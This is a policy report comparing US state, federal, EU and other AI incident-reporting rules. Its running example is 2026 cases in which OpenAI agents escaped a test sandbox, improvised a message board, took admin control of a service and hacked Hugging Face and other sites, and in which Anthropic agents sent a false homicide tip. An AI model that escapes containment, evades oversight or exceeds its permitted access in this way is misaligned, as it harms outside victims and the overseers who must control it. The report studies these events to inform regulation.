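SB 53 gives the state one other way to learn about problems inside a company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Their safety frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI had treated the warnings in May and June as evidence for such an assessment, a summary might have alerted the state. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and a quarterly schedule is far too slow for dealing with an agent already on the internet.

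### What changes in New York and Illinois

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts New York's deadline at 72 hours, a fifth of California's ordinary limit. It also lists the state's RAISE Act as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protection. This is a weakness because the law's enforcement may depend on employees.

New York also gave oversight of frontier developers to a different kind of agency, a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A financial regulator is used to supervising the same companies year after year. That experience seems more useful than Cal OES's experience of coordinating emergency response to disasters when the main task is to find out what went wrong inside a company, as it was in the 2026 incidents.

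A shorter deadline helps only if the event is reportable and the company knows about it. If New York's limit had applied to OpenAI's two cases, OpenAI would have met it for Hugging Face, counting from the day it made the connection, and missed it for Medicare. The results are the same under California's limit.

Illinois's SB 315 will add a third state framework in 2027. Companies that operate nationally will then have to check each serious event against several laws. California's SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of the state's own reporting rules, but has no similar provision for reports made to other states.

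### The attempt to amend SB 53

A spokeswoman for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The required review covers who has to report but not which events they have to report, because it leaves out the definition of "critical safety incident".

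At an oversight hearing on 27 October, California lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" set of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would widen the definition of a reportable incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents and cut the ordinary reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. Developers would have one hour to tell an authority if lives were at imminent risk.

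AB 1 would also change who has to report. The computing threshold would fall tenfold, to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. That would cover a well-funded company that has few customers but is training very capable models.

The bill would also have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers, which may do more for reporting than the new deadlines. A 24-hour limit doesn't help when nobody has noticed an incident, but an evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs might have asked in May why its agents were reaching the internet. Cal OES would gain the power to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.

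Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, strongly supports AB 1 but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems first. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces the current law, is a co-sponsor. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign or veto the bill. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposals.

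## What do the European Union and other governments require?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" since August 2025, five months before California's requirement began. An incident can qualify under the Act without causing 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But the Act mainly regulates products on the European market, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test inside the company, so lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

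### Two duties in one law

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, those for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
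|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened |
| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 15 days at most; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure |
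| Start date | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | August 2026, according to the Commission's 2025 announcement |

The duty in Article 55 took effect a year before anyone could enforce it. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, says the rules began on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date, while older models had two more years to comply. The AI Office gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026. During the year before that, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), it supported implementation, received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before the AI Office gained its formal powers.

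The date when Article 73 takes effect is less certain. In draft guidance published in 2025, the European Commission gave the date as August 2026. That November, its Digital Omnibus package proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 would have little to apply to until those rules took effect, so August 2026 is an unreliable estimate of when companies must start filing reports.

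Article 55 matters more for escaped agents, because developers rarely build a frontier model for one high-risk use. It requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty to keep track of incidents could help with slow detection, which was the larger source of delay in the 2026 cases. A provider that barely monitored its agents might break the law before it missed a deadline, although the Act sets no standard for how much monitoring is enough.

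### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes (DLA Piper, 2025).

- **Death, or serious harm to a person's health.** One victim is enough, and the harm can be indirect. If police in an EU country had acted on a false tip like the one in Philadelphia and badly hurt a suspect, the model's developer might have had to report it.
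- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Both adjectives must apply. An agent that shut down a power station for a day would cause serious disruption, but a lawyer could argue that restarting the station had reversed it.
- **Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights.** Privacy and non-discrimination are the obvious examples.
- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The Act gives no sum of money. Nor does this part of the definition settle whether stolen code or data counts as harm to property, which would decide many hacking cases.

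DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidelines with worked examples, but they cover only Article 73, not the duty on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). They still give some idea of how the Commission reads the definition. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, infringements of rights are reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. One example is credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions.

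The EU's harm thresholds are much lower than most of California's. A single death is reportable even without any loss of control, and so is property damage far below $1 billion. But the EU has no counterpart to California's deception category, which requires no harm. A model that deceived its developer, or left its sandbox and did nothing further, would not meet the EU definition.

That omission is odd, because the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Providers must therefore prepare for losing control of a model, but under the Act's definition they don't have to report a loss of control until it leads to harm.

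### What the Code of Practice and the guidelines add

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice shows providers how to comply with the Act. It adds cybersecurity breaches to the events that signatories report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

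Applied to the Hugging Face case, the five-day limit could have required a report before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI's investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. If that was a reportable breach, the deadline would have been 10 July, the day before the main intrusion began. OpenAI could argue that its agents' misuse of its own service was not yet a serious incident. If the five days started only on 20 July, when the two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's models, the deadline would have been 25 July.

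Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Neither the guidelines nor the code can change the Act. A provider may decline to sign the code and show that it complies in some other way, and a company that disagrees with the Commission's reading of the law in the guidelines can challenge it in court. Both documents still matter in practice because the Commission also decides which companies to investigate. A signatory that ignored the five-day deadline would have to explain why it had accepted that deadline earlier.

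In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reports under Article 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the template as following the code's list of required information. According to act legal, the Commission also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives a cautious legal department some reassurance, but it is much weaker than a safe harbour because it does not stop the Commission from using the report's contents.

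None of these documents sets a clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no damage. The Next Web gives the example of the old German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over for two months. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts, but they stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The facts about the models give some support to both claims. OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research prototype. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI therefore had reporting duties for it. If the prototype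 had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues instead that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the case to the AI Office. This reading fits the research prototype well, but Küsters attributes the attack to an unreleased model and does not discuss GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument is therefore less convincing for this incident than for one like the Medicare breach, where the agent was an internal-only model.

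MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the exemption explicitly excludes testing in the real world, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. A developer could argue that it had planned a laboratory test and that an accident does not change that. The Commission could argue that laboratory conditions ended when the agents reached another company's servers. Because the exemption is meant to protect research, and there is little reason for it to cover damage to outsiders, the Commission's argument seems closer to its purpose. The developer's argument may fit the wording better, since "testing in real world conditions" most naturally describes a trial that somebody meant to run.

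Another objection would remain even if the Act covered both models. Fischer and Presta observe that the attack arguably produced none of the four outcomes in the definition. The agents' theft of private code could be considered harm to property, but the objection is a good one on the text of the Act alone. The Commission's position is that cybersecurity breaches count, but that position does not bind a court.

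So the case for a duty to report depends on whether a released model was involved and whether the Commission's reading of "serious incident" is right. If no released model was involved, Küsters's objection would apply, and a company willing to litigate could challenge the Commission's reading. Neither problem is rare. As Küsters points out, developers run their most demanding capability tests before release, so the exemption covers the period when an escape may be most likely.

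In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) see the same weakness in American laws. They expect the models that developers use internally to be more capable than public ones and often to run with fewer safeguards, and they want transparency laws to shift their focus from deployment to these models. Küsters thinks the Commission could clarify the EU's position through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. By September, lawmakers and legal experts were also discussing amending the Act. Clarifying the position would be quicker, but a clarification in the code or guidance would again be non-binding.

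### The AI Office's first enforcement test

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

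On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin, relaying the report, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed that day that the Office had sent requests, but did not name the companies.

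The word "investigation" may overstate how far the process has gone, since the publicly known steps are demands for information. Finding a company's documents insufficient is different from finding that it broke its duty to report.

The AI Office can go further if the answers do not satisfy it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Maria Federica Martino Lena, 2026) lists its powers to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Next Web reports that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

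Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that incomplete or misleading answers to an information request can lead to a fine. The Office can therefore avoid some of the argument over definitions by asking what happened, without first proving that the company should have reported it. However, according to Constantin, lawyers contend that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. If they are right, a company could resist questions about a test as well as the duty to report it.

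OpenAI seems to have read its duty narrowly in other cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) reports that the company had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

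Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about it from OpenAI. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not file one. A late filing would not explain the difference, because The Next Web's article appeared first. That article describes OpenAI's framework for disclosing such incidents as still to come, so it predates the framework's publication on 16 September. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not tell reporters when the report in question had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident or, if it did, whether it did so "without undue delay".

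Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. The Office does not have to rely on the developer alone. Mätzler notes that it has also launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, much as California's AB 1 would place state evaluators there.

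Martino Lena supports better access but doubts that it is enough, because providers still partly decide what counts as safe and how much testing a model needs. GovAI sees another weakness in EU law, which requires neither an independent investigation after an incident nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. So the AI Office may learn a great deal from OpenAI's answers without any of it reaching a rival about to run the same kind of test.

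### Australia, the UK and the OECD

Australia responded to the Medicare breach with public criticism from the prime minister and a parliamentary inquiry. It was also planning a national AI Safety Institute, stronger standards and closer cooperation among regulators. These plans did not begin as a response to the breach, since the government had set out its broader approach in July, before OpenAI told it what had happened.

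In *AI near misses*, Gleb Tsipursky argues that they will remain incomplete without a public register of near misses, which the new institute could run. The public would see standardised summaries, and regulators would receive fuller, confidential reports. Most of Tsipursky's examples involve organisations that use AI to make decisions, such as a benefits system that wrongly flags hundreds of applications before staff step in. A register built around those cases would need separate rules for a foreign developer whose agent enters a government server.

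In the UK, an escaped agent can trigger the much older duty to report personal data breaches. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, explains that the reporting rules under UK and EU law apply in the same way when an attack has no human attacker. But the duty covers only personal data, so it would not apply if an agent took only source code or, as OpenAI says of the Medicare case, aggregate statistics and file names.

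The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has developed a common reporting framework meant to let governments describe AI incidents in the same way. It also runs a public monitor of incidents, but it cannot require developers to report them. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD framework wherever possible. If other governments do the same, a developer could reuse much of one report when it files the next.

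The OECD's monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the attack as an incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. A month later, *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) classed a warning about models escaping their tests as a hazard because the news coverage mentioned no actual harm. These entries carry little legal weight, since AI wrote their summaries and the OECD does not present the monitor's contents as its official view. The hazard category is still a useful model because it covers escapes that cause no damage, which the EU's definition does not.

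A shared format would not by itself get a warning to the right government. Article 55 directs reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and it does not mention victims outside the EU. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share information with other countries once they have confidentiality agreements, and they urge the United States to use this provision. With such an agreement, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach sooner, but only if OpenAI had told the AI Office. The Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, since the agent ran on an unreleased model and caused no obvious serious harm.

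## What has the US federal government proposed or asked for?

On 25 June 2026, 16 days before the main attack on Hugging Face, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous model behaviour whether or not it hurt anyone. By early December, Congress had not passed it or any of the wider AI bills that followed. In October the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published a definition of an incident that is broader than California's or the EU's. The agencies' guidance is voluntary, and no federal statute clearly backs the White House's demand.

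### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran, a Texas Republican, called the bill an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). He also thought a bill limited to reporting had a better chance of passing than a broad one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to identify and designate models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, along with their developers. A company that fine-tunes an existing model would also be covered if its changes made the model pose such risks. Because the act sets no computing threshold, Commerce could designate a dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train, which California's law does not cover. The drawback is that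 no developer would have to report incidents until Commerce had finished designating.

The bill lists seven kinds of "reportable activity":

- Signs that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive the people testing or operating it, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, gain access it has no permission for, or otherwise undermine its operators' control.
- Theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them or a credible attempt to steal them, including signs that the model is trying to smuggle out its own weights.
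- Capabilities that could help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, on a scale that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- Evidence that a model, unprompted, can automate or greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes the consequences could be serious.
- Capabilities that would help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise have built.
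- Near misses, in which one of the events above was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or an outsider prevented it.
- Anything else related to serious harm that Commerce adds by regulation.

None of the seven requires an injury, and several don't require the model to have done anything. A developer would have to report a new model's hacking ability even if the model had never left its sandbox. This requirement would probably cover any model that could repeat the Hugging Face attack, so Commerce might receive a report about nearly every new frontier model.

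The list has no category for harm as such. If a model killed a patient by mistake, without evading anyone's control, the developer would not have to report it unless Commerce had added a category for such cases. The EU's definition would cover that death, but not an escape that harms nobody.

### Why a behaviour trigger works differently

A reporting requirement triggered by an AI system's behaviour, rather than by injury, can alert a regulator while there is still time to prevent harm. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Had Moran's bill been in force and covered those models, a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the attack. Even if the clock had started only on 5 July, when investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, the report would have been due on 12 July, in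 the middle of the attack. An injury trigger would not have required a report at all.

The behaviour trigger is harder to enforce. A death usually leaves evidence outside the company, such as hospital records or a lawsuit by the family. Evidence that a model tried to resist shutdown may exist only in the developer's logs, and if the developer doesn't report it, the government is unlikely to find out. The trigger also depends on a judgement about what a model was "attempting" to do. OpenAI and METR studied the same agents at length and still disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

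Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so the bill excludes some of this behaviour. The exclusion applies only if the behaviour came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour is not a sign of what the model would do once deployed. The exclusion probably would not have applied to the OpenAI incident, because nobody designed the test, ExploitGym, to make agents attack an outside company, and one of the two models involved was already a released product. OpenAI could still have argued for it, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking and OpenAI found that its model could be far less prone to attack infrastructure in ChatGPT's usual setup.

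### "Knows, or reasonably believes"

The seven days start when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, so a company could not wait until it was certain. The bill directs Commerce to accept first reports with incomplete facts and to require supplements as more information emerges. OpenAI delayed its notice to Australia because it wanted to finish its own investigation, which would not have been a good reason to miss the bill's deadline.

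The phrase seems to require that somebody actually formed the belief. It doesn't include "should have known", so the time limit for reporting might never begin for a developer that never checked its logs. It also leaves unclear whose belief counts inside a large company such as OpenAI, where staff saw the agents' message board weeks before senior leaders understood what it meant.

The bill would make Commerce require faster reports of any activity that poses an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but it sets no deadline for them. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell Congress about a report of that kind and 30 days for any other. It would notify the party leaders in both chambers and the chairs of six committees. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes the 48-hour rule as covering evidence that a model can autonomously improve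 itself. Under the bill's text, the rule would cover such evidence only if it also posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

Under Moran's bill, the maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence. A report filed 30 days late could cost a developer up to $60 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. Commerce could also subpoena records and witnesses to check whether a developer had complied. The bill includes a form of safe harbour that would bar regulators and courts from using a report against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Anyone who obtained the same facts independently could still sue.

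### The FRONTIER Act's shorter deadline

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much broader plan three weeks before Moran's. Their discussion draft of 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier-model provisions as a separate bill. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), cut the deadline to 72 hours.

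The bill's four triggers closely follow California's SB 53, but the sponsors removed the injury requirement from two of them.

| Trigger | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Must result in death or bodily injury | No harm required |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same thresholds |
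| Loss of control | Must result in death or bodily injury | No harm required |
| Deception of the developer | No harm required, but must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |

The bill copies California's 24-hour rule for emergencies, but a small change in wording fixes a problem with that rule, which usually requires a report too late to help the first victim. Under the July text, a developer whose agent was loose in a water company's network would have had to call the police within a day, even if no one had been harmed yet.

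The July text did not define "loss of control", so the 72-hour rule might have missed the case that Congress was reacting to. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the term, but OpenAI's John Lindsay had told California legislators that whether this counts as loss of control depends on factors such as whether humans could contain the model. A company that stopped its agents within hours could say that it never lost control of them.

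The reporting period would start once a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is stricter than Moran's wording because it applies once the developer has the facts, even if no one has drawn the right conclusion from them. If the administrator-level access that OpenAI found on 5 July counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the main intrusion.

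The reporting duty and the fines, which could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, applied to anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. California fines only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies and could sue developers that failed to report.

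The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, which looks like a mistake. Anthropic's Kyla Guru had said that a model below the frontier took part in the company's own break-ins. If training becomes more efficient, more models that can do the same will fall below the threshold.

The July text would also help the government learn about incidents that a developer had missed or hidden. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. The organisation would have access to their records, staff and systems, and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. Smaller developers would have to hire an auditor only once a year, and those below $50 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending would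 not need one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the AI Kill Switch Act the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, and would require companies to report incidents, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally applies to models that took at least $100 million in computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

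The events that could lead to a shutdown include a model hiding its capabilities or evading a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The death and damage thresholds are much lower than the 50 casualties and $1 billion in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, even though a shutdown is far more drastic than filing a report. A high threshold is easier to justify for an order that could close down a company's main product than for a report.

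### Where the bills stood in December

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have displaced state rules on incident reporting. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending in September. Trahan has since published a revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally signed on to the new bill.

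Two more proposals appeared in late November and early December. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and House Republican Celeste Maloy. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of the bill on 19 November. By 4 December it was a discussion draft that had not been formally introduced.

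Hashim and colleagues compare these three bills on testing, licensing and liability, and give no reporting deadline for any of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation system for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. A regulator with that power could act on a report that a model had escaped, whereas California's emergency office can do little more than read the report and pass it on.

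The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external use. These evaluators might notice an escape themselves, as might the state evaluators in California's AB 1. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability gives developers a reason to contain their agents, but it also encourages them to say as little as possible when containment fails, because a candid report could help a victim's lawyer. Moran's bill would address this by keeping reports out of court.

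Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

None of these proposals is likely to become law quickly. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan and Schiff more than Moran, although Moran's bill is narrow enough for either party to adopt or copy into a larger one.

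### What the White House demanded

Before the White House acted, the leading AI companies had voluntarily committed to being more open about how they develop frontier models. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about these commitments (ARI, 2026). The organisations called the commitments a step forward but "ultimately only voluntary", and complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The complaint was fair, since several of those incidents had become public only because victims or outside researchers found them.

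In early October the White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Within days Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip. The task force responded that companies must disclose such incidents "immediately" and repair any damage without delay, according to Hoefer.

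"Immediately" is a stricter deadline than any in the bills, but vaguer. It could mean within an hour of the first alert, or as soon as a company has understood what happened. Either way, it would not have shortened the ten weeks Anthropic took to notice the false tip.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force chose Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, to work out how AI companies should tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Choosing a Pentagon official suggests that the White House sees these events mainly as a national security problem. Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act would instead send reports to Commerce, a civilian department. If both systems were set up without coordination, a developer would have to report to two departments during an emergency, possibly using two definitions of an incident.

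### How federal agencies define a control incident

The day after Michael's appointment, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a document recommending ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The document uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

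NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those policies, controls or measures "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

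Several words in the definition matter a good deal:

- **"Uninstructed"** means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, which is known as prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.
- **"Implicit"** covers limits that nobody wrote down. OpenAI meant each agent in its test to work alone, so the improvised message board could qualify even if no instruction had forbidden it.
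- **"Significant"** has no scale yet. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, and in the meantime advise companies to write their own. Two companies could therefore classify the same escape differently.

The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". This is broader than the near-miss category in Moran's bill, which excludes events that the developer's own safeguards stopped. For example, an agent coming close to breaking out of a sandbox might count as a near miss under the agencies' definition even if the sandbox held. Developers can learn from such events which safeguards work and which fail.

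The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face attack was both. An agent that made payments or moved machinery without permission could cause a control incident without hacking anything. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a similar case.

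Because the action must be uninstructed, a company may have to investigate an event before it can classify it. An agent that suddenly attacks an outside server might be following commands hidden in a file, or it might be acting without any instruction, and responders will not always know which within a few days. The White House task force avoids this problem by considering a wider range of events. According to Hoefer, these include breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards).

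Some of the advice seems to respond to the summer's incidents, although the document does not name them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, routing any internet access through a monitored gateway and assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They also want developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. This would help developers detect incidents sooner, because victims sometimes notice first, as Hugging Face did.

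Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The system is still unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting attended by more than 400 people. It still listed information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers and the companies that use their models, among the areas for future work.

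### What could make a company comply

The October document describes its practices as voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking a federal rule. But a plaintiff suing over an escaped agent could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, as lawyers do with other industry standards in negligence cases. A company that publicly promised to follow the practices and then didn't might also face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission.

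It is less clear whether the task force's demand is mandatory. A White House statement does not create a legal duty without a statute or regulation behind it, and existing federal laws cover only some incidents, such as breaches that matter to investors. But the administration can pressure developers in other ways. POLITICO reported in July that the administration had already restricted advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise this approach. A company that needs the White House's goodwill to release its next model has a strong reason to report an incident when asked, even if the law does not require it.

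That pressure depends on who is in office and is unlikely to work equally well on every company. It gives a developer with a release planned for next month a strong reason to disclose details of an incident the government already knows about, but it may also tempt the developer to keep quiet about one the government has not discovered, since reporting it could delay the release. A statute with a fixed penalty and a safe harbour would make the consequences of reporting easier to predict.

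The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could find an incident that the developer had missed or decided not to report. Whether the government would learn of the incident depends on whom the auditor must report to.

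## Where should the line around a reportable incident be drawn?

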